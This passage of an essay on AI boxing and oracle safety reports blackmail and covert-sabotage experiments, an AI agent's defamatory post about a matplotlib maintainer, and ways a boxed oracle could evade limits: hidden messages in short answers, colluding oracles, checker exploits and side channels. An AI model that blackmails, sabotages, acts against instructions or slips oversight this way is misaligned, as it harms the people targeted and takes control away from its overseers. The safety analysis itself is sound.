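Suppose the secret would cost the gatekeeper L if it came out, and giving in would cost them C, perhaps because they would lose their job. Call the chance that the secret comes out p if they refuse and q if they give in. A gatekeeper who considered only their own losses would give in when

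(p − q) × L > C.

Suppose exposure would cost the gatekeeper $50,000 (L) and giving in would cost $20,000 (C). A gatekeeper who is sure that the AI will expose them if they refuse, and stay silent if they give in, has reason to give in. If they think there is a 70% chance that it will expose them even if they give in, giving in saves them only 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 on average. That is less than the $20,000 it costs, so they should refuse. If the AI has no way to tell anyone, exposure is equally likely whether they refuse or give in (p = q), so the threat is worthless no matter how damaging the secret is.

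In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, language models threatened to reveal private facts to put pressure on people. In February 2026, an AI agent outside any laboratory attacked a real person's reputation after he turned down its work.

### The blackmail experiments

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as an email account or a web browser, often with little supervision. Anthropic first described blackmail by such an agent in the system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports how the company tested them. According to a passage the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog, the testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails that implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

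In June 2025, Anthropic published a fuller study covering 16 models from several developers. Its partners included University College London and Mila, a Canadian research institute. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave the models control of an email account in a simulated company, so the models could read about its fictional staff and write to them.

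The researchers called what they found *agentic misalignment*, meaning that an agent takes harmful actions to achieve its goals or keep itself running. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a news report on the study, the scenarios pressed the models to choose between abandoning their assigned mission and misbehaving. The models often resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later post on its response, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

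Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, named two triggers for the behaviour in a statement that appears in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* One was a conflict between the agent's goals and its developers' goals, and the other was a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. Either was enough by itself, so developers could not make the situation safe by removing only one.

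### How much a contrived test can show

Lynch said the team had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. Critics concluded that the researchers had built a story around the result they wanted. The scenario relies on several coincidences. The agent learns of its replacement and of an affair at the same moment, the affair involves the person responsible for the replacement, and the ordinary ways of objecting are closed. A language model continues text in whatever way seems to fit, and blackmail fits this text very well, so the model may simply have been finishing a piece of fiction in which nobody could get hurt.

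The researchers accept that the scenario is unrealistic, but say they were looking for any situation in which a model would do something this harmful without being told to. Safety training is supposed to prevent blackmail even in far-fetched situations, so one example is enough to show that the training failed. The possibility that the model took the emails for fiction offers little reassurance, since real emails can read like fiction too. Lynch reported that the prompts written for Claude elicited blackmail from every other leading model the team tried, so the behavior is unlikely to be a quirk of one system.

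This defence supports the claim that such situations exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Suppose a model manages 10 million inboxes, and one in a million contains both a plan to replace the model and a secret about the person responsible. A 96% blackmail rate would then produce about ten cases. If only one inbox in a billion contained both, there would probably be none. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, which defends experiments of this type, calls for research on how likely the behaviour is in the real world. It also calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that people could compare test prompts with the ones businesses use.

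A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was also meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a legitimate reason to stage a demonstration, but people should not quote the 96% as if it were a forecast.

### What later models did

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same evaluation. The company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that later training did too little to discourage it. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools.

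Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A different kind of example, in which a human user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

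The last result is the most reassuring, because a model can learn to pass one test without becoming safer elsewhere. For example, training on invented temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also says its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own in some circumstances. The perfect scores show that a developer can remove a known behaviour from a known scenario, but they are weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it found a new form of pressure.

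Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models from six developers in simulated jobs to look for new failures. In two cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered private information to serve a user's motives. In one run, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another scenario, it searched an ex-wife's files to build a dossier for a user's settlement with her, then removed the traces.

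OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed private facts without making any threat. Lynch and colleagues placed it on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In some runs it helped him hide the payment from investors. In one, it told the lawyer handling the closure what it had found in the founder's files. It later warned investors not to rely on his figures, although he had told it to stop acting. The model could have been wrong about him, and nobody can take back an email to investors, though many people would sympathise with what it did. The researchers think it should have refused to help any further and taken no other action.

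The researchers also checked whether models behaved differently when they suspected a test. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on an AI model, and the project's leader restricted Gemini's right to post in the team's discussion channel. Gemini then secretly altered a file so that the experiment had no effect. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11. In 12 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). That difference is far too small to be meaningful with so few runs. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

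Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for scenarios in which models would behave badly, and adjusted those scenarios to particular models. The rates they report therefore don't show which developer's models are safest.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) gives a first-hand account of an agent that targeted him. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the software. AI tools had flooded the project with poor contributions, so it required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

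An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make part of the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to set up AI agents on their own computers and let them act freely on the internet. Shambaugh rejected the change under the project's policy. The agent then searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him, and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It presented some invented details as fact. It published the post on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. In that comment, which Willison quotes, the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder." In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including that "Research is weaponizable".

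Shambaugh compares this to the blackmail experiments. The comparison is fair, because the AI met a refusal and looked for facts to use against the person who had refused. But a blackmailer offers silence in return for compliance, and this post was already public, so giving in would not have kept anything quiet. In the terms used above, p and q were both 1, and the attack gave Shambaugh himself little reason to change his mind. It could still put pressure on someone who hoped for a retraction, or on the next maintainer, who has now seen what can happen after a refusal.

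The material was also fairly harmless. Shambaugh asks what would have happened if the agent had found something he needed to hide, or had invented an accusation and sent it to his family with a fake picture.

### What the operator did

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, in a statement that Shambaugh published, and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and then mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post.

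A short file in plain English set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, not to be "an asshole" and not to leak anything private. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. The privacy rule would have done little to protect Shambaugh, because an agent can build an attack from public facts.

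Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He favours the first partly because the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea, since a single message from the operator would have been enough to prompt the attack. Nobody can verify the operator's statement or the personality file. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* adds a general reason for doubt, since it reports that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans.

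Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack, because harassment that takes little effort and can't be traced is a danger either way. It matters more for boxing. If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows what a person can do with an agent, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do by itself when an overseer refuses it something.

### Whether the pressure worked

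The maintainers did not accept the code. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the particular machine, which Shambaugh says would have kept them from merging it anyway. The agent eventually posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The post did better with strangers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked straight to its blog. This is his impression, not a survey, but it suggests that the attack could persuade people who heard only one side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, which the site later admitted. The article added false information about him to the public record from a second source, unconnected to the agent.

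Shambaugh was an unusually difficult target. He knew how such agents worked and recognised at once that he wasn't being pursued by an obsessive human. He had already removed his details from the companies that sell personal data, and he had time to write a reply the same day. He says the reply has worked "for now", but someone who had a secret and a nervous employer, and who didn't know what OpenClaw was, might have given in.

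### Facts in, threats out

In both cases one channel brought the facts in and another made them usable.

| | Email experiments | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Channel in | The company's email | The web and the project's public records |
| What came in | The planned replacement and the affair | Shambaugh's past work and personal details |
| Channel out | Sending email | A blog and public comments |
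| If only the channel in were closed | No affair to threaten anyone with | A general complaint, or an invented accusation |
| If only the channel out were closed | A secret the model could not pass on | A draft that nobody read |

The last two rows are deductions from how the cases worked. Closing the channel in keeps the agent from learning true secrets, but it can still threaten people with lies. An AI that knows only a person's name can accuse them of something, and they can lose their job before anybody checks whether it's true. Closing the channel out removes both kinds of threat, because secrets and lies do no damage if they reach nobody, but it also stops the agent from answering email or submitting code, which is what people wanted it for.

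A common compromise is to let the agent write messages but have a person approve each one. This would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator had read the post and cared enough to block it. It works less well against blackmail inside a company. If the approver is a colleague of the target, the colleague learns about the affair from the draft, so the approval step itself leaks the information. If the approver is the target, no one else sees the draft, but the target still receives the threat. An automatic filter that blocks personal information would avoid both problems, though it might miss a hint that only the target would understand.

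Closing one channel also helps little if others stay open. In the sabotage simulation, the project leader restricted the model's right to post, but the model could still change files and used them instead.

### What carries over to a boxed AI

Neither system was strictly boxed. The models in the email experiments were allowed to send messages, and only the company was fictional. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine, but its operator had set that up to keep the agent from accessing their personal data, and the agent could still use the internet freely.

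Both cases are evidence of how AI models are disposed to act, but neither shows an AI getting past a box's restrictions. Several developers' models, after ordinary safety training, used a secret against the person who stood in their way, without anyone suggesting it. Newer Claude models no longer do this in the original test, but overseers still can't assume that a boxed AI would never try it. The threats had power mostly because the models had access that a strict box would deny.

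An oracle with only one reader can threaten to reveal a secret but has no one else to tell. Adding a second overseer or having staff read the logs is a sensible precaution against persuasion, but it gives the oracle someone to tell. Suppose the oracle infers from an overseer's questions that the overseer has an illness they have hidden from their employer. It could threaten to mention the illness in its next answer to a colleague. If colleagues always read the logs, the oracle can't threaten to tell them what an overseer confides in the conversation, because they will see it anyway. This doesn't protect facts that the oracle has inferred but not yet written down.

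The oracle could also threaten revenge after its release. For example, an overseer might have a secret whose exposure would cost them $50,000, and think there is a 10% chance that someone else will release the oracle. If they believe it would then reveal the secret only if they had refused its demand, refusing has an expected cost of $5,000. The threat grows as release becomes more likely, so a laboratory that plans to free its AI eventually is more vulnerable than one that plans to switch it off.

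Splitting control between two people protects better against blackmail than against persuasion, because one good argument might convince both of them, but to blackmail both the AI needs a separate secret about each. If it has usable facts about one employee in ten, and the secrets of the two people who hold the release codes are unrelated, there is a one in a hundred chance that it has such facts about both.

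Blackmail is harder to notice than sincere support for an AI. Blake Lemoine believed in LaMDA's cause and argued for it in public, so Google knew his views. An employee under threat has strong reason to hide the threat and find a respectable excuse for giving the AI what it wants. A laboratory could encourage staff to report threats by promising not to punish those who do for what the AI knows about them. If that promise cut the cost of exposure from $50,000 to $10,000, exposure would cost less than the $20,000 cost of giving in, and the overseer would do better to report the AI.

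## Oracles limited to short answers

An oracle that can only answer yes or no cannot state a promise to cure a disease or a threat to reveal a secret. Several researchers have therefore proposed making a boxed AI safer by limiting what it can say. Their proposals range from asking it everyday questions with a fixed set of answers to building a machine that outputs only a single bit.

### Safe questions

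Yampolskiy ranked ways of communicating with a boxed AI, from free conversation down to no contact, and recommended a level in between. Overseers would ask only *safe questions*, which he defined as questions that people could eventually answer without the AI's help. The AI would choose from a restricted set of answers, and experts could review each question beforehand.

In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising and asks the AI which to try first. Each would take about three years to develop and test. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who guesses will have the cure after three years half the time and after six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. A truthful AI reduces this to three years. A hostile one raises it to six, but an unlucky guess would have caused the same delay. A one-bit answer also leaves little room for a hidden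 message.

This reasoning works better for one question than for twenty. Someone who guesses will get twenty such choices in a row wrong only once in 1,048,576 attempts, whereas a hostile AI can do it every time. Experts who review the questions one at a time could easily miss this, because each answer alone would be no worse than an unlucky guess.

Good safe questions are also hard to find. A scientist rarely knows that one of two treatments works and that neither has a delayed side effect. If the AI picks the right cure ten times in a row, people will want to ask it for a cure nobody has thought of, which is not a safe question.

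Safe questions have the advantage that people can check the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles, recommends testing a random sample of answers to questions that people could solve themselves. The overseers should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the questions they will test. If 1% of its answers are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if it lies once in 10,000 answers, checking 1,000 of them has only a 10% chance of finding the lie.

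### Yes, no or undetermined

The same paper suggests *throttling* the oracle's output, for example by allowing it to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The oracle would then need much longer to manipulate anyone.

An answer chosen from three options carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 100 answers carry at most about 158 bits. A letter of the alphabet takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so 100 answers can encode 33 letters. That is enough for "Let me out and I will cure your daughter", which has 32 letters without spaces. An oracle allowed to write free text could send that message in its first reply.

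An overseer who saw 100 short answers about chemistry would have no reason to read them as letters, so this figure probably overstates the danger of a hidden message. But limiting the length of each answer gives little protection unless the number of answers is also limited, because overseers can themselves assemble a long output from many short answers. Someone who wants a computer program from a yes/no oracle can ask whether the program's first bit is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on. A program of 1,000 bytes takes 8,000 questions, and a script that asked one every second would finish in about two and a quarter hours.

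Allowing slightly longer answers does not always leak more information. A probability to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. Finding the same number by repeatedly halving the range takes ten yes/no questions, whose answers also carry 10 bits. Limiting the oracle to yes/no answers leaks less only if the overseers settle for less detail.

Short answers also need long questions. To learn whether a new drug is safe from a yes/no oracle, overseers have to describe the drug, the illness and probably the patients. They might send in twenty pages to get one bit back, and the AI learns about the people who wrote those pages. The companion paper considers limits on the oracle's input less useful than limits on its output, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question. It would also be better than its overseers at finding patterns in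 what they wrote, so they could not know how much they had revealed.

Another precaution in the paper is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one. Very short answers weaken this check. If two oracles both lie in reply to a yes/no question, they will always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. With 1,024 possible answers there are 1,023 lies, and two oracles that picked lies at random would have only a 1 in 1,023 chance of matching.

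### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a more precise version of this plan, the *low-bandwidth oracle*. They assume that the AI may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one thing it could say would eventually lead people to release it. As a defence, the overseers restrict the AI to a list of permitted answers, L, none of which would lead to its release.

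If the list of possible answers is short, people can read all of it. At ten seconds per answer, one person could get through 1,024 in under three hours. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing any shorter message. If K were 20 characters, the oracle could write up to 19. Letters and spaces alone would allow more than 10²⁷ such messages, too many for people to read, so safety would depend entirely on the estimate of K.

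That estimate would be very hard to make, because the shortest dangerous message depends on who is reading it and what they have just asked. If they asked whether to release the oracle, K is one word. Schroeder de Witt's argument about the patient's bill, in which a single well-chosen bit does serious harm, also applies here.

The list keeps dangerous answers out, but the oracle also needs a reason to give good ones. If L is a list of companies and the overseers want to know whose shares will do best over the next week, they can use the reward

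R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company the oracle names, r(o) is that company's actual rank at the end of the week, and |L| is the number of companies. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the second-best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the overseers might not have to explain the question, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer from the list what they want. People could then use the oracle for goals they can recognise but not define. This would make it more useful, but it would have to understand its overseers very well, which Chalmers had wanted to prevent.

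The reward also has to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle aims only to maximize the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers. The designers can reward each answer separately, but they would still have to make sure that the trained oracle has no goal beyond the next reward.

### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe one

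Overseers who allow only very short answers may be tempted to get a longer one by combining answers from several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the overseers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Each oracle chooses from 32 answers that the overseers have judged harmless, but the two halves can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has judged. For example, each combination might be the number of a computer chip design, and one design might have a hidden fault that would connect the oracles to a network. Each half of that design's number is harmless alone, because 31 sound designs share it, but together the halves direct the overseers to the faulty chip. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, a safe list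 L does not guarantee that L × L, the set of all pairs of answers, is safe.

Two oracles can each supply half of a design that would free them without exchanging messages. If both can work out which design would do so, each can also work out which half to give. Episodic reward does not prevent this, because neither oracle's episode ends until the overseers have used the combined answer, and escaping earns more reward than answering honestly.

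Overseers can avoid the problem if they can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. They run the first oracle, test its answer, reward it and shut it down, and only then start the second. This would work for finding one faulty lamp in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, if they could test a whole row at once. It would not work for a combination lock, because they could not test half the combination on its own.

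Using more oracles also raises the chance that at least one will escape. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes relying on many different boxed superintelligences, acknowledges this risk. If each of 20 boxes has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%.

### Answers that steer people

A short answer can do damage without containing a hidden message. An overseer might ask whether a new method of inspecting an AI's reasoning could ever work. If the oracle answers "undetermined", the laboratory may fund other work and never build a method that would have exposed the oracle's plans. The answer carries at most 1.58 bits. The overseers are unlikely to find out that it misled them, because they have stopped the work that would have shown this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*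 accepts that throttling cannot prevent an oracle from pushing human development in a particular direction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a partial check for decisions about research funding. The overseers give the oracle a list of projects, fund the one it chooses and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, which gives it a reason to choose well. The check gives less protection to a project the oracle wants to suppress, because on a list of 100 projects, that project has only about a 1% chance of getting the random grant.

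Publishing a prediction can make it true. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for correctly naming which of two companies' shares will rise more next week. Without a prediction, company A's shares would rise by 3% and company B's by 1%. The overseers publish the oracle's answer, and investors buy shares in the company it names. If this buying adds 5 percentage points, naming A results in rises of 8% for A and 1% for B, while naming B results in 6% for B and 3% for A. Either answer would earn the full reward, so the oracle can pick the company that suits its own plans. If the buying adds only 1 point, B's shares would rise by just 2% even if the oracle named B, so A is the only correct answer.

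Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if answering it does not change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where o′ ranges over the answers in L. In words, the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing must also have the highest expected reward when it is free to answer. The share question can fail this test when publicity adds 5 points, but it passes when publicity adds 1. A question about next week's weather passes easily, because the weather does not depend on the forecast.

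Overseers have to judge this before they ask, and their most important questions are often about people, who react to predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the problem by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

### One bit from a proof checker

Yudkowsky has described an oracle that can hardly steer people at all, the *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms sufficient for nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from these axioms. Nobody reads what the AI writes. A program checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and is then destroyed with burning thermite.

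This device has the same 1-bit capacity as a yes/no oracle, but it is considerably safer because a yes/no oracle can lie in either direction. As long as the checker works and the axioms are sound, the AI can't make the provability oracle output a 1 for a false statement. It can deceive people only by withholding a proof it could have written. Overseers can guard against this by treating a 0 as a sign that no valid proof arrived, not as evidence that the statement is unprovable.

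Yudkowsky accepted that the complete system might work, but objected that it would be of little use for protecting the world from dangerous AI. In his own field, most of the work is thinking up the right theorems, and researchers rarely have an exact statement that lacks only a proof. He guessed that the system would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own field by only a week or a month. Letting the AI suggest theorems as well could make it more useful, but theorems about how to build an AI would again give it a rich channel, through which it could influence the design of future systems.

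Whether the objection holds depends on what people need from the machine. Someone who already has a design for an encryption system and a precise statement of its security could gain a lot from one trustworthy bit.

### What one bit about the Riemann hypothesis would have left out

One question Yudkowsky imagined asking the device was whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's AI, Claude. They did not use a box of this kind, and Alpöge published the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

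Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines. Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. If we assume 30 characters a line, the proof could carry more than 3 billion bits.

A provability oracle would have replaced all of this with a 1. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so this answer would have told them little about prime numbers. Someone already 99% sure would have gained −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.015 bits about whether the hypothesis was true. They would have learned more about the AI. Williams notes that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis,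 by the end of the year.

Mathematicians wanted the proof itself. Williams quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect solving them to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Mathematicians now plan to spend months studying the proof for such ideas, but it is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains any.

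The checks on the proof show how much work it takes to make a single bit trustworthy. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and sets out four conditions. The Lean version of the hypothesis must mean what mathematicians mean by it, the code must compile, the theorem proved must be exactly that version, and the proof must be valid. A provability oracle that checked only the last condition could output a 1 for a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

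*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results for all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof. Most entries are one word, such as "pass" or "accepts". Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Using a coding agent was reasonable because the proof was published and dozens of other people were also testing it. It would be a mistake inside a box, where the AI that wrote the proof could also affect the report on it.

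Checkers can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a brief cluster of bugs in Lean's core checker and similar programs. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response to the concern, he built con-leche, a formally verified checker, which the Lean community used on the Riemann proof.

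A bug in the proof checker could let a boxed AI do more than pass off a false theorem. The checker outputs only one bit, but the proof it reads may be billions of bits long. If a specially written proof could make the checker run commands, the AI could bypass the one-bit limit.

Overseers could also remove choices that do not affect the mathematics before letting people read the proof. If the AI could pick between two equally good names for each of 175,187 modules, the names alone could carry 175,187 bits, about 21,900 characters of plain text. A program could erase that message by renaming every module according to a fixed rule. The AI's choices about how to argue would remain, and these are what mathematicians want to study.

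### Putting a price on a channel

If one bit is too little, overseers have to decide which wider channels are worth opening. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* proposes that the expected benefit of each bit must exceed the harm, and applies this rule to the tools for studying a model as well as to its answers.

*Interpretability tools* show researchers what is happening inside a model, such as which internal values rise when it reads a certain word. The display depends on the AI's own computation, so a sufficiently capable AI might be able to shape what researchers see. The trainees worry most about tools that produce a lot of data and little insight.

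The following invented figures illustrate their rule. Benefits and costs are in the same arbitrary units, and the cost per bit is ten times higher for the more capable AI because it is better at manipulation.

| Channel | Bits | Benefit | Cost with a weak AI | Cost with a capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, as a whole percentage | 6.7 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Transcript of a conversation | 50,000 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
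| Detailed record of internal activity | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

All three channels are worth opening with the weak AI, but only the test score is worth opening with the capable one. The trainees similarly conclude that, for a sufficiently capable model, a team should remove an interpretability tool unless its benefit justifies the risk, though they admit this is counterintuitive. They would consider closing the least efficient channels as soon as there was a small but real chance that the AI was about to become far more capable.

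After the automatic tests that give a single score, the team would run experiments that look for specific signs of misbehaviour, then use tools that give a rough picture of the model's goals, and finally use finer tools that look for deception. If the model failed at any stage, the team would retrain or shelve it. The trainees would still communicate with a superhuman AI through some channels, such as multiple-choice answers that many experts examine at length.

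Logs and performance measurements can easily carry more information than the oracle's answers. Ten yes/no answers a day carry at most 10 bits, while a graph of the computer's workload that records one of 256 levels every second can carry up to 691,200 bits a day. An overseer who limits the oracle to those ten answers but also watches the graph leaves the larger channel unrestricted.

The pricing rule could take away the tools that might tell overseers whether an AI is deceiving them, and overseers need to know this more as the AI becomes more capable. The trainees partly recognise this problem, since they note that an AI might be able to hide its intentions in some channels but not in others. A bit from inside the model might then be worth far more than a bit of its conversation, and also be less dangerous. Nobody has measured either price for a highly capable AI, and the trainees expect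 even a small improvement in such estimates to be hard.

Bits are also a poor unit of risk, because one bit can do far more harm than another. Harm may not rise steadily with message length either. If K really is the length of the shortest dangerous message, any shorter message is harmless, but a message just one character longer could be disastrous.

Besides limiting capacity, a short list of possible answers lets the overseers decide before they ask a question what they will do after each answer, and drop the question if any of those actions would be unacceptable. They cannot do this for free text. It also becomes impractical after a few questions, because ten questions with three possible answers each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of answers.

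## Designs that give the AI no reason to influence its readers

An oracle that must choose from a short list of answers can't write a treatment plan or explain a proof. Another approach lets it write answers of any length but sets its rewards so that they don't depend on how readers react.

Ordinary rewards depend on how readers react, because a published forecast can make itself true, as with the two companies' shares. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that scoring an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. Developers could remove that incentive by always shutting the oracle down without a reward before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to answer well.

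### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* to get around this. The oracle must write its answer before a random device, which it cannot influence, determines whether anyone will read it. Usually, perhaps 99 times in 100, people read the answer, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. In the remaining cases, called *erasure events*, nobody ever reads it. An automatic program waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

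Let F be the number people want to know, such as a company's profit next year, and let o be the oracle's answer. E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error. Writing 𝔼 for expected value, P for probability and Var for variance, the oracle's expected reward is

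𝔼[R] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −P(E) × (Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)²).

When E happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot change F. The oracle therefore controls only the last term, which is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E]. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but does not change which answer is best. The oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer.

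*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result using a diagram of which events affect which. The oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world doesn't affect its reward. The oracle can still communicate a lot of information, because people can ask it many questions at once and add up the scores.

The design suits warnings particularly well. People who ask what will go wrong next year hope to prevent it, so they want to know what would happen if nobody had warned them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so people would not lose any real answers.

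### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction.

Company 20 makes 6 if nobody sees a prediction, and a fully trained oracle predicts 6. If the system erases the answer, the profit is 6 and the error is zero. If the public reads it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the oracle is wrong by 1.8. The network learned only from erased answers, which had no effect on profits, so its error on them fell to zero. An error remained on published answers because publishing a correct counterfactual prediction adds 30% to the profit. If every company came up equally often, the average squared error on published answers would settle at about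 19.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be right, but only because publishing it raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence profits this way, but its published forecasts are wrong. Readers who knew the formula could correct 6 to 7.8, but real markets have no such formula. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test safety, because such a small network could not have manipulated anyone.

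Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" once someone reads it. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also see the answer. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if announced, so an oracle that had to give a single self-consistent answer would be choosing the startup's chance of success.

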